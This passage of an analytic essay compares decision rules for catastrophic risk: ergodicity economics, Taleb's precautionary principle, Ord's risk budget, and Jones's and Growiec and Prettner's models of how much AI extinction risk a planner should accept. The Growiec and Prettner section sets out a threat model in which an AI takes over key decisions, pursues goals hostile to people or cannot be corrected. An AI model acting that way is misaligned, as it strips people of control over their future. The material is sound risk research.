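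Doctor and colleagues also criticise the growth rate as a goal, using an example of two processes that each run for three rounds from a starting wealth of $10,000. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Process B has a 99.99% chance each round of multiplying wealth by 10, and otherwise multiplies it by 10 to the power of −200,000. It has a more than 99.9% chance of ending at $10 million. Nearly everyone would choose B, but A has the higher average growth rate, because it loses three powers of ten a round while B loses about 19 on average.

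The growth rate would be the right guide in a long enough game. Over 100,000 rounds, a player of B should expect about ten disasters, each of which wipes out 200,000 tenfold gains. But that doesn't help someone who will play only three rounds. Logarithms also behave oddly near zero. Over three rounds, process A is certain to leave practically nothing, while B does so with a probability of about 0.03%. The rule still prefers A because B's disaster would leave even less, and the logarithm treats that difference as enormous. A planner who followed the rule could choose the certain collapse of a civilization over a tiny chance of a deeper collapse.

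Their criticism of the Copenhagen experiment, based on an early draft, has two parts. First, participants could predict the result of adding ten sums more easily than the result of multiplying ten factors. People are usually more cautious when they are unsure of the odds, which alone might explain the extra caution on the multiplicative day. Second, only the final sum was real money, so a proper test would apply the utility function to that sum and not to each choice separately. Skjold and colleagues answered part of this by showing wealth throughout and by checking that differences in luck and in the variability of wealth did not explain the shift. But they still modelled each choice as if it stood alone, so the second criticism still applies.

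Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call the programme traditional growth optimisation "with a new metaphysical justification". This is fair for multiplicative wealth, where the rule is Kelly's and Samuelson's objection to Kelly applies unchanged. Peters and his colleagues add an extension to other dynamics and a prediction about how people will respond to them. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, including Peters (2023), in *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, take Ford and Kay to mean that the theory works only where time has removed all uncertainty. They answer that uncertainty is large in the situations their model covers, and that the laboratory results show the model's predictions differ from those of expected utility theory.

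How much the two theories differ depends on the problem. Toda analyses the choice between a safe asset and a risky fund. In that problem, an investor with CRRA utility subtracts a penalty for volatility in proportion to γ. The long-run growth rate is the same expression with γ set to 1, so the two theories agree exactly at that value. If the fund is expected to return three percentage points more than the safe asset and has a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximiser and the investor with a γ of 1 both put 75% of their wealth in it, while an investor with a γ of 3 puts in 25%.

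Ford and Kay nevertheless hold that growth optimisation is always incompatible with expected utility theory. Both claims can be true if compatibility requires more than giving the same answer to one problem. Someone maximising growth would use a linear function in one Copenhagen session and a logarithm in the other, whereas someone with fixed preferences over wealth would use the same function in both.

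Toda's conclusion is harsher, as the title *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* suggests. Toda argues that the programme has produced hardly any predictions that evidence could refute, and offers a test case. A person lives through youth, middle age and retirement, earns an uncertain income, and decides at each stage how much to spend and how to invest the rest. A doctoral student in economics could set up and solve this problem, but Toda does not see what growth maximisation implies for it. The word "pseudoscience" goes too far, because the portfolio rule is a testable prediction, as Toda accepts, and the 2026 experiment tested numerical predictions that the theory had fixed beforehand and that could have failed. Toda's point about spending is much stronger. A person who saved everything would have the fastest-growing wealth but never enjoy it, and a civilization that cared only about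 growth would have the same problem.

### Risks that average out and risks that everyone shares

Peters and Adamou also argue from evolution that growth-maximisers will gather more resources than others in the long run and come to dominate their environment. Evolutionary theory supports this for some risks but not for others. In 1996 the economist Arthur Robson distinguished risks that strike each member of a population independently from risks that strike all of them together. Natural selection favours different behaviour in each case.

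Imagine two varieties of an annual plant. Each plant of the steady variety always leaves three offspring. Each plant of the risky variety leaves either six or one, with equal probability, for an average of 3.5.

Suppose first that each seed's outcome depends on the patch of soil where it lands. In a large population, about half of the risky plants do well each year, so the risky variety multiplies by about 3.5 each year. After ten years it has about 276,000 plants for each founder, against 59,000 for the steady variety. Selection favours the risky variety, and the best rule for a plant is to maximise its average number of offspring.

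Suppose instead that the outcome depends on rain, which falls on every plant or on none. A typical decade has five wet years and five dry ones, so the risky variety multiplies by 6 five times and by 1 five times. That gives 7,776 plants for each founder, far fewer than 59,000. The risky variety comes out ahead in only 17% of decades and about 1% of centuries. Its average over all possible decades is still 276,000, but a few very wet decades account for most of it.

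A third variety could do better than both in the rain-dependent case. If a quarter of its plants follow the risky pattern and the rest follow the steady one, it multiplies by 3.75 in wet years and by 2.5 in dry ones. After a typical decade it has about 72,000 plants for each founder. Biologists call this bet-hedging, and some desert plants do something similar by leaving part of their seed dormant even when it rains. The quarter is a Kelly stake because it maximises the average logarithm of growth. More generally, Robson, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner show in *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth* that maximising growth is equivalent to maximising utility when risk is individual, and to choosing a growth-optimal portfolio when risk is shared.

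Ruin makes the contrast much sharper. If the risky plants leave either seven offspring or none, the average is again 3.5. A large population still grows as before if the risk is individual. If the risk is shared, the variety has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten years. The average of 276,000 plants per founder then comes entirely from the one case where it survives, with 282 million per founder.

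The same distinction applies to people. Suppose everyone on Earth takes a medicine that kills one patient in a hundred, independently of the others. About 80 million people die, but the chance that humanity ends is practically zero. A technology with a 1% chance of killing everybody has the same expected number of immediate deaths and gives each person the same 1% chance of dying. Somebody who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer one to the other, but the difference matters to people who care about what comes after them.

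In ergodicity economics, how cautious a society should be depends on whether its risks are independent or shared. A society can let thousands of independent companies or laboratories take large risks, because it pools much of what they gain and lose and can judge them by something close to their average result. It should be far more careful with a risk that everyone faces at once. This seems to be the theory's most useful implication for civilization, and it does not depend on the dispute over the foundations of economics.

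A moral conclusion would need much more than the evolutionary result. Selection explains which varieties are common after a long time, but it does not show that the other varieties' strategies were mistaken. A person who values plants in proportion to their number would rate the two risky cases equally, since the averages are identical. Selection also requires competitors. A plant variety that takes shared risks is eventually outnumbered by one that does not, but humanity has no known rival that would replace it by being more careful.

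### Would other civilizations supply the missing average?

Peters (2011) allowed that an ensemble average can be a good approximation when many nearly identical and independent copies of a system really exist, as with the molecules Boltzmann studied. He thought this irrelevant to human decisions, because "the real sample consists of exactly one system". But if other civilizations exist, perhaps humanity is one of many such systems, and the ensemble average could be relevant to its decisions.

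In a passage that Doctor and colleagues quote, Peters says that the members of an ensemble must not only exist but also exchange resources if they are to benefit from its average. Exchange makes a large difference even in small groups. A lone player betting on his coin loses about 5% a round in the long run. If two players each toss their own coin, then pool their money and split it equally after every round, they lose only about 0.2% a round. Three players who do the same gain about 1.6%, and a very large group gains almost the ensemble average of 5%.

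A hundred civilizations could do something similar in Cowen's game if survivors could resettle the lost worlds. Their pooled total would typically grow by about 1.5% a round, and the chance of losing all hundred at once would be about one in 10³¹. Strictly speaking, a growth-maximiser would still refuse to join because a total loss remains possible, but with a chance this small, that refusal is more a reason to doubt the strict rule than to avoid the game.

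Humanity has no such arrangement with anyone. Civilizations too far apart to help one another would each face the gamble alone, no matter how large the universe was or how many of them it held. The people of each would have a 49% chance of dying in the first round, and their descendants would gain nothing from a second Earth in another galaxy.

It does matter to someone who cares equally about all civilizations and wants to maximize the total. If a million of them each play one round independently, the total rises from a million Earths to about 1,020,000, with a standard deviation of only about 1,000, so an overall gain is almost certain even though each civilization is gambling. Peters's demand for an exchange of resources makes sense for an investor who wants to spend the winnings, but an impartial person can value gains that go to others elsewhere.

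Even this person should stop at some point if the universe is finite. After 20 rounds, the expected number of survivors out of a million is 1.4, and the chance that anyone is left is about 76%. After 30 rounds, that chance is about one in 600. Starting with more civilizations would only delay extinction. With 10²², the expected number of survivors would still fall to about one after 75 rounds. In an infinite universe, some would always survive, and the average per original civilization would keep rising by 2% a round. But the total value would be infinite whether or not anyone played, so comparing totals would no longer help anyone decide whether to play.

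All of these figures are based on the assumption that civilizations win and lose independently, which may be the weakest assumption. The 49% could reflect luck that varies from place to place, or ignorance about a fact that is the same everywhere. If a new technology is either safe for everyone who builds it or fatal for everyone who builds it, and nobody knows which, a million civilizations that build it will all flourish or all die, so their number does not average out any of the risk.

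## Never risk ruin: the case for a strict limit

If a risk that everyone shares cannot be averaged out, one answer is to refuse any such risk that could be fatal. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, developed this answer with four colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). The paper starts from a rule in environmental law that people often shorten to "better safe than sorry". Cases such as asbestos explain the rule's appeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time somebody did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

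Taleb and colleagues apply their "non-naive" precautionary principle only to actions that might cause irreversible harm on a global scale, up to the extinction of humanity or of all life, because a broader rule could block almost anything. They argue that nobody should take such an action without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and that the people proposing it carry the burden of proof. For other risks, they accept weighing precaution against other considerations.

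### Local harm and systemic ruin

Whether the principle applies depends on how far the harm can spread and how large a single event can be compared with all the rest. In 2008, trouble at some financial firms spread to others around the world because they depended on one another. The size of the largest events depends on the tails of the distribution. Human weight has thin tails, so nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but wealth has fat tails, and one person can own more than the poorest two billion put together. Independent events tend to add up to thin tails, while events that set one another off produce fat ones.

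| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

Taleb and colleagues' main examples are nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A reactor meltdown can do terrible damage, but its reach is limited and scientists have studied it extensively, so a government can sensibly weigh the costs and benefits of a small nuclear programme. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and they enter almost everyone's diet, so Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on them. However, they explain in much more detail how the crops would spread than how that spread would end in ruin.

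They hold that cost-benefit analysis fails for systemic ruin, partly because it relies on experience. Nobody can learn from extinction after it happens, and having avoided it so far proves little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the gun is safe. Doubt about the odds is a further reason for caution, because a less reliable model means a wider range of possible outcomes, and the extra good outcomes cannot make up for the extra chance of ruin. Someone who distrusts climate models therefore has more reason to be careful.

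They also argue that multiplying harm by probability breaks down for extinction. They measure harm as the amount of destruction added up over the time it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite.

### The argument in steps

1. Ruin is, by definition, irreversible.
2. Small risks accumulate, so that even a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, taken often enough, makes ruin all but certain.
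3. A "one-off" exception does not stay one-off, because whatever justified it will justify the next one too.
4. No gain offsets ruin.
5. Humanity should therefore refuse any action that carries a genuine risk of ruin.

A complete ban on risking extinction depends on the claim that no gain could compensate for it. If that claim is true, even a single small risk is unacceptable, and the premise that risks accumulate adds nothing to the case. If some gains could compensate for extinction, accumulation shows only that humanity should not keep taking such risks without limit, and one gamble with a large enough prize could still be worthwhile.

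The infinite sum is poor support for that claim. The same reasoning would make a permanent improvement in human life infinitely good and the permanent loss of one beetle species infinitely bad. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) quotes the philosopher John Broome's reply that there must be a limit to how bad anything can be for a finite species on a finite planet.

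A better defence drops the sum and treats survival as a condition that comes before other aims. Other moral rules have this form. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) mentions the jurist Starkie, who held in 1824 that a court must never deliberately convict an innocent person, however many guilty people it could convict by doing so.

### Stricter than any finite aversion to risk

Even a very cautious person who maximises expected utility has a price. Let u₀ be the utility of the world as it is, u₁ the utility of the prize, and u₋ the utility of extinction. A gamble with a probability p of extinction is worth taking if (1 − p)u₁ + p·u₋ is greater than u₀, which means

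p < (u₁ − u₀) / (u₁ − u₋).

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff. It is above zero whenever the prize is an improvement and extinction has a finite value. For a planner with a γ of 2, doubling consumption adds 0.5 to utility. If extinction counts as −100, the cutoff for a doubling is 0.5/100.5, or about 0.5%. If it counts as −1,000,000, the cutoff falls to about one in two million. Strict priority for survival sets the cutoff at zero, however large the prize.

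Strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that includes it, however small the chance. Most people act roughly as this axiom requires. In Smith's example, they will drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, although the trip could kill somebody.

One way to model strict priority is to give extinction a utility of minus infinity. Like the Kelly rule, this model cannot rank options that all carry some risk. Smith imagines a doctor with three cures for a deadly disease, which have a 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 chance of causing a fatal reaction. If death has a utility of minus infinity, all three cures come out equally good.

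The better way is to pick the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe, and use ordinary expected utility only to break ties. The doctor then chooses the third cure. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Stefánsson notes that it satisfies all the standard axioms except continuity. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the method to several possible catastrophes by minimising their expected number.

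### Russian roulette with everyone's lives

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote a leading AI textbook, has made the best-known comparison between AI development and a game of ruin. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he accused governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) also reports that Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies want to stop racing but cannot do so alone, because rivals would overtake them and investors would remove them. He therefore wants governments to act.

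Executives' estimates of the risk from AI are roughly comparable to the odds in Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers gives a 17% chance of death. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) lists three estimates of the chance that AI will cause catastrophic harm: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Elon Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, because catastrophic harm need not mean extinction, and because a person who declines to play is safe, while a world without advanced AI still faces other dangers. But unlike the betting models, it captures the problem that the companies are staking the lives of people who never agreed to play, many of whom would object even if the odds were good.

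In NDTV's *Chernobyl-scale disaster warning in AI pioneer Stuart Russell's note to world*, Russell calls on governments to "set acceptable levels of risk" for each type of consequence, rather than to require zero risk. For extinction he has suggested one in 100 million to one in a billion, because he thinks it should be well below the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown, which he put at one in ten million per year. He concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. That implies a risk of about one in a thousand, which would fit a 10% chance spread over a century. Sources differ on the nuclear benchmark, and Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* gives it as one in a million.

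*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects nearly all such risks. Its example is playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The chance of surviving is about one in 83 million, and raising the prize to a billion dollars a round would not improve it. People who accept an extinction risk because the benefits are attractive will get equally attractive offers in future. They may promise to stop later, but the same reasoning will let them postpone stopping every time, so they have to set the limit now.

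This is a good warning about institutions, because a government that has made one exception may well find the next one easier. It is weaker as a logical argument, since a government could accept one particular gamble and no others. One commenter also replied that building AI successfully might bring lasting safety, with no further gambles to face. The commenter still favoured working towards a coordinated pause of several decades, because extinction from any other cause seemed vanishingly unlikely for the foreseeable future.

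*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to policy. It proposes that countries stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, since nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

### When standing still is dangerous too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the standard objection to strong precaution, which is that it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so strong precaution forbids strict regulation, inaction and everything in between.

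Taleb and colleagues reply that their principle covers only systemic risks. Crossing the road risks one life, and the harm does not spread. They also exclude vaccines and the limited use of antibiotics, and they see no conflict between the principle and the trial and error behind most technical progress. This reply answers most everyday examples, but not cases in which doing nothing also carries a systemic risk. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb’s Precautionary Principle Paper*, makes this objection using an argument from the physicist David Deutsch. Precaution relies on present knowledge being good enough to keep civilization going, but that knowledge may contain fatal mistakes that only new knowledge could correct. Taleb and colleagues themselves note that mass extinctions have occurred at intervals of millions of years. A species that stopped inventing would probably face one eventually.

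A ban offers no guidance when every option risks extinction. Lexical priority does, but it is not always cautious. If advanced AI would cut humanity's total risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99%, the rule would require people to build it, even if it made everyone permanently poor. The LessWrong essay makes a milder exception for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction, and another for cases where the alternative is a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent global tyranny.

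Taleb and colleagues distrust this kind of trade. They argue that stopping the activity that creates a threat is often wiser than adding a new intervention, which may bring systemic risks of its own. When supporters of genetically modified crops point to famine, Taleb's group answers that hunger has safer remedies, such as turning less American corn into ethanol. Rupert Read, the philosopher among them, advised in a talk that people should look for paths that do not risk ruin, unless they are in "a genuine triage situation", according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Precautionary Principle reworked* (2016).

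Looking for a third option is sensible, and critics who present a choice between two dangers often fail to do so. But some threats, such as asteroids, do not come from human activity, so doing less cannot stop them. Deflecting an asteroid would be the kind of added intervention that Taleb and colleagues distrust. If AI and its absence both carry a real risk of extinction, humanity may already be in Read's triage situation, where the ban is not enough to decide what to do.

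### Where to put the threshold

Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, had its first test run in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Some went to court. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, concluded that there was no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks that the experiment was justified but that nobody could be 100% certain it was safe. Strict priority would have required cancelling it over even the slightest remaining doubt, however valuable the physics.

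Taleb and colleagues avoid some of these results by treating certain risks as practically zero. The Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life. New technologies have no such record. For these, they speak of "genuine" risks, and Read speaks of "sane possibilities of ruin", but a regulator could not use either term to decide which risks count.

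A numerical threshold would tell officials which risks they can ignore, but Stefánsson argues that it creates a trilemma. If officials ignore any extinction risk up to one in a billion, and one more dissenting professor raises the officials' estimate just above that figure, they must cancel the experiment whatever its benefits. A trivial change in risk then has an enormous effect.

Blurring the threshold removes the jump but can make preferences circular. Stefánsson imagines God repeatedly offering a government a little more national income in return for a tiny increase in the chance of extinction. If a tiny increase can never turn a negligible risk into a serious one, each deal is better than the one before. But after enough deals the risk is plainly serious, and the government should prefer the position it started from, which completes the circle. It could escape by holding that at some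 point neither accepting nor refusing a deal is permissible, but then it would have no permissible choice.

Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. Stefánsson finds the same sharp cutoff in an earlier version of that idea.

The trilemma is a stronger objection to a strict limit as a theory of value than as a regulation. A speed limit also has a sharp cutoff, where driving one kilometre an hour faster becomes illegal, but nobody infers that this small difference in speed matters enormously. Stefánsson accepts that lexical priority may lead to better decisions in practice than trying to calculate uncertain probabilities and utilities exactly. But if a threshold is only a useful convention, its defenders have given up the claim that no gain could ever justify a risk of ruin. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, states a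 graded rule that doesn't depend on this claim. The worse a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Defenders of a strict limit can also leave the exact figure open and place the burden of proof on developers. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) do this in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, and Russell wants developers to show, before release, that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit. This requirement can amount to a ban if the limit is very low. A developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than once in 100 million uses. Nobody can run tests in which one failure ends the world, so the developer would need a convincing theory of why the system is safe.

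### A budget instead of zero

In passages from his book *The Precipice* collected in *What is existential security*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls zero risk "an impossible target" and says that trying to reach it might do harm. He instead proposes "a strict risk budget over our entire future", which each generation would draw on sparingly. In his example, the risk of existential catastrophe is 1% this century and falls by a tenth every century after that, to 0.9%, then 0.81%. The chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is then about 90.5%, even over an unlimited number of centuries.

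A budget meets the LessWrong demand to set a limit now, but it limits the total risk instead of the risk of each decision. It would allow the Large Hadron Collider and still be very strict about AI. The lowest of the three executives' figures is a 10% chance of extinction, if we take catastrophic harm to mean extinction. A technology with that much risk would exceed the whole budget in Ord's example.

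Someone also has to set the size of the budget, and Ord's figures are only an illustration. A generation that uses half a percentage point of risk on a new technology leaves less for later generations, so it has to judge whether the benefits justify that much risk. That means comparing the value of the gains with the value of what extinction would destroy, which strict priority was meant to avoid.

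## Weigh the gamble by the curvature of utility: economists' models of AI and extinction

Governments already weigh money against the risk of death when they write rules on road safety or pollution. Charles Jones applies the same method to the risk of extinction from AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much of that risk a benevolent planner should accept if AI would also make everyone much richer. The paper contains two models, and Jones reworked the second for the journal version (2024).

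Both models need a price for a year of life. American agencies count each death that a rule prevents as a benefit of about $10 million, which is equivalent to paying $1,000 to remove a one in ten thousand chance of dying. A typical 40-year-old has about 40 years left, so each year is worth $250,000. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. Jones writes this ratio as v(c) because it varies with consumption, c.

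Jones gives death and extinction a utility of zero and adds a constant, ū, to the CRRA formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1.

The constant ū matters here because it determines how much better an ordinary life is than death. It would make no difference to a choice between two bets that everyone survives. Jones measures consumption in multiples of today's American average and chooses ū so that v(1) = 6. With a γ of 2, this gives u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Because extinction has a finite value in this model, a planner with logarithmic utility can also accept an all-or-nothing bet, which Kelly's gambler never would.

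### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, the planner chooses how many years, T, to run a dangerous AI. Each year of running it raises consumption at a rate g and carries a hazard δ of extinction. Consumption therefore ends up at c = c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is then proportional to

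e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Running the AI a little longer adds g × c × u′(c) to the survivors' utility, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also costs δ × u(c), the extra chance of losing everything. The planner should stop when these are equal, which means

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate both cancel out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

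If g is 10% and δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and another year with the AI is worth the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. A year of life is worth six years of consumption today, but that value rises as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and being alive matters more. How quickly it rises depends on γ.

| γ | v(c) | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction |
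|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below six, and none of these planners would switch the AI on. The break-even hazard is g/6, or about 1.7% a year, whatever the value of γ. A planner with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the hazard is 1%, but no risk if it is 2%. Jones calls these two rates "completely made up", and nobody could hope to measure the hazard accurately enough to tell them apart.

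The formula also implies, though Jones does not point it out, that a planner with logarithmic utility accepts more total risk as the technology gets safer, because the AI can run for longer. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, that planner would run it for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction to make people 1.2 million times richer. As the hazard approaches zero, the accepted chance of extinction approaches 63%. A planner with a γ of 2 accepts at most about a 5.4% chance, whatever the hazard.

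These results also assume that nothing improves once the AI is off. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year before and after the AI runs. Much of what the AI offers would then come without it, only later, so the planner has less reason to take the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard while the AI runs, a planner with near-logarithmic utility runs it for 15 years instead of 37, and a planner with a γ of 2 never starts it.

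The post also tests a six-month pause that cuts the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth of 30%. The pause usually lowers welfare slightly, because it delays the gains. It helps only when γ is low and either the planner is patient or the hazard falls to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. Planners with a high γ gain little from a lower hazard, even though they are more cautious, because they would run the AI only briefly.

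### A one-time chance of extinction

In Jones's richer model, consumption grows over time, and building the AI carries a one-time probability δ of killing everyone. If everyone survives, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity. The AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the risk cutoffs from the 2023 version.

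| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The γ = 2 case can easily be checked by hand. In Jones's baseline, the future loses weight at 2% a year, half from discounting (after allowing for births) and half from mortality. A life at the utility ceiling of 7 is therefore worth 7/0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth without AI gives 325, and 10% growth with AI gives about 342. The planner should accept the gamble if the chance of survival is above 325/342, so the cutoff for extinction risk is 4.9%. Infinite consumption gives the full 350 and raises the cutoff only to 7.1%.

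Utility today is one seventh below the maximum that consumption could ever provide. Ordinary growth would close half of that gap, after discounting, so the ordinary future already provides 93% of the maximum. Even infinite wealth could add only the remaining 7%.

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly work with a γ above 1. But the tables skip the values between about 1 and 2, where measured values often lie. A γ of 1.5 gives a cutoff of 10% for fast growth and 17% for infinite consumption. The AI executives' estimates of catastrophic risk run from 10% to 25%, so at a realistic γ the model doesn't clearly show whether the gamble is worth taking.

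The cautious results depend on the ceiling staying fixed, and there is good reason to doubt that it will. According to the forum post, Trammell pointed out that new products change what money can buy. Someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, so the highest possible quality of life was lower then. If AI's inventions doubled the ceiling from 7 to 14, the planner with a γ of 2 would accept a 54% risk for infinite consumption. Economists estimate γ from choices among things people can already buy, so their estimates cannot show how much better life could become. A planner who expects AI to bring only more of today's goods should be very cautious, but the case for the gamble is much stronger if they expect entirely new kinds of good lives.

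A cutoff also compares building the AI now with never building it. Jones points out that delay may be better while safety research can still lower the risk. A 3% risk might be below the cutoff and still be foolish to take if ten years of work could reduce it to 1%.

### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

The ceiling limits how good a year of life can be, but not how many years a person lives. Jones says that mortality gains are "in the same units" as existential risk, since both change how much life people get. Under the baseline assumptions, a person can expect the equivalent of 1/0.02 = 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67, so a person would break even by accepting a 25% chance of immediate death in return for the extra years. With a γ of 2, the halved death rate alone would justify a risk of 26%, and growth of 10% adds only three percentage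 points.

This result holds in the later work. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarises the published paper as a cutoff of 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3, rising to about 25% if AI halves mortality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also compares the risk from AI with the years of life people might gain.

In the 2023 version, part of the effect comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. When the planner barely discounts the future, this faster growth outweighs everything else. Jones tries an effective discount rate of 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. The future with AI then counts for about eleven times as much, and the planner accepts a 91% chance of extinction even with a γ of 3. If AI doesn't affect mortality, the same concern for the future makes the planner accept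 less risk. The cutoff for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% for a γ of 2 and 0.9% for a γ of 3, and it approaches zero as discounting disappears.

Jones gives another example to show that faster population growth isn't essential. Suppose the same number of people are born every year, and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%, because twice as many people would be alive at any time. The published model separates people's discounting of their own lives from the planner's discounting of future generations. According to the forum post, the model's cutoff is 25% when people discount their own futures by 1% a year.

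*Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a blog post, objects that a technology able to double lifespans would surely affect births too, so it lets AI change the population growth rate directly. If that rate rises from 1% to 2% a year, the accepted risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%, and still faster growth would justify almost any risk. The post then gives the planner concave utility over the number of people, with a ceiling, and the accepted risk drops to 8%. That is close to Jones's figure for infinite consumption alone, because at today's population extra people add almost nothing under this function. The post also reports 36% for a utility that is logarithmic in population, but this figure means little because the post sets today's population equal to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present world has the same value as extinction.

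The large mortality cutoffs also assume that medicine without AI never improves. If it could cut the death rate to 0.75%, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth would fall from 29% to about 18%. The large cutoffs further assume that the gains require the dangerous AI. If a narrower medical system could deliver most of the same cures at less risk, the planner should build that one instead.

### Growiec and Prettner's much lower cutoffs

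Jones's planner faces the danger once and is then safe. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider several other ways for things to go wrong. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, begin with four questions about AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Does it arrive (with probability p₁)? Does it take over the important decisions (p₂)? Do its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃)? If they don't at first, is it impossible to correct them later (p₄)? The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which people in the field call p(doom), is then

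p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities to one half gives 19%. A world in which such AI is certain to arrive but takes over only 30% of the time can give about the same total. The two worlds have very different growth prospects, so a single p(doom) figure is not enough to decide whether to go ahead.

The paper describes five kinds of failure. The AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue too narrow a version of what they need, leaving out something like fresh water, or too broad a version that includes something lethal. It might run an economy whose side effects slowly become deadly. Or it might stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

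Growiec and Prettner treat a γ of 1.5 as realistic, and assume a 3% discount rate, with annual growth of 30% with AI and 1.75% without it. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate, one-time extinction risk only if it is below 0.28%. The planner also accepts AI that is certain to cause extinction, provided that this happens at least 196 years later. The two thresholds are equivalent because discounting at 3% for 196 years shrinks a loss to 0.28% of its size. Few people would find guaranteed extinction acceptable for that reason, and rejecting it means rejecting the discount rate.

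The paper also considers an AI that starts with good goals but cannot be corrected and causes extinction after 50 years. The planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this, on top of a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction. If the hazard instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the AI.

The cutoffs vary greatly with γ. The last column of the table gives the value of a year of life today implied by the paper's figures, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses a value of six.

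| γ | Highest acceptable one-time risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Implied value of a year of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years | 3 |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 430 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 47,000 |

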